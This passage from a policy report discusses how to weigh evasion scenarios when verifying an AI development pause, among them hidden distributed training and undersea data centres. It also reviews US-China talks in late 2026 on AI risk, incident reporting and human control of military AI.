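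Critics can also say that the numbers are made up, and in the worked example they are. A single figure of 21 percent would be misleading, whereas the range from 2 to 67 percent shows how little anyone knows. Comparing the assumptions shows which research would help most. If a conclusion changes within the range, the analyst should say that the evidence doesn't settle it.

Avoiding numbers doesn't remove the problem. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret. That could mean a 95 percent chance of detection, which would deter a cheater whose possible gain is nine times its possible loss, or an 80 percent chance, which would not.

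Opponents of an agreement can use any evasion scenario that has not been ruled out as a reason to reject it. Daley describes a cycle that could follow, in which doubts about compliance lead to demands for more access, more access increases the fear of spying, and governments then restrict access, which leaves more doubt. He wants new demands for access to depend on tested evidence. Anyone who proposes a scenario should have to say how large the violation is, how long it takes and what would happen without the agreement.

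A scenario that meets those conditions can lead to a better treaty. For example, after studying undersea data centres, Teague and colleagues proposed that the parties agree to host small underwater microphones where such sites might be built. Negotiators can add that proposal to the treaty text, which they couldn't do with a general warning about hidden data centres. However, no procedure can stop a politician from ignoring the comparison, and Daley expects his measures only to slow the cycle.

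### Official steps in late 2026

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks but had announced no limit on AI development for inspectors to check. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI.

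Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed to create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the channel was not yet operating, and officials were relying mainly on direct contact between senior figures, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters.

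The United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Their accord could matter for tracking chips, but China is outside the group and criticised it as exclusive. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, are not signatories either.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

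An evasion analysis of this understanding would stop at the first step because the understanding has no public text. The governments have not said which operations count as major or how much a human must do. A commander who approves every machine recommendation within a second might or might not be complying, and a satellite image would look the same whether or not the commander complied.

Trump has sent mixed signals about going further. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*), but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

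Researchers are further ahead than the governments. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) described three complementary approaches in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, one based on oversight, one on proof and one on infrastructure. They cautioned that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, and discussed how the two countries could develop them in ways both would trust.

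The two governments could do that work through an official dialogue. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a coordinating group with subgroups that include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Such a subgroup could begin testing monitoring instruments before the governments agree on any limit.
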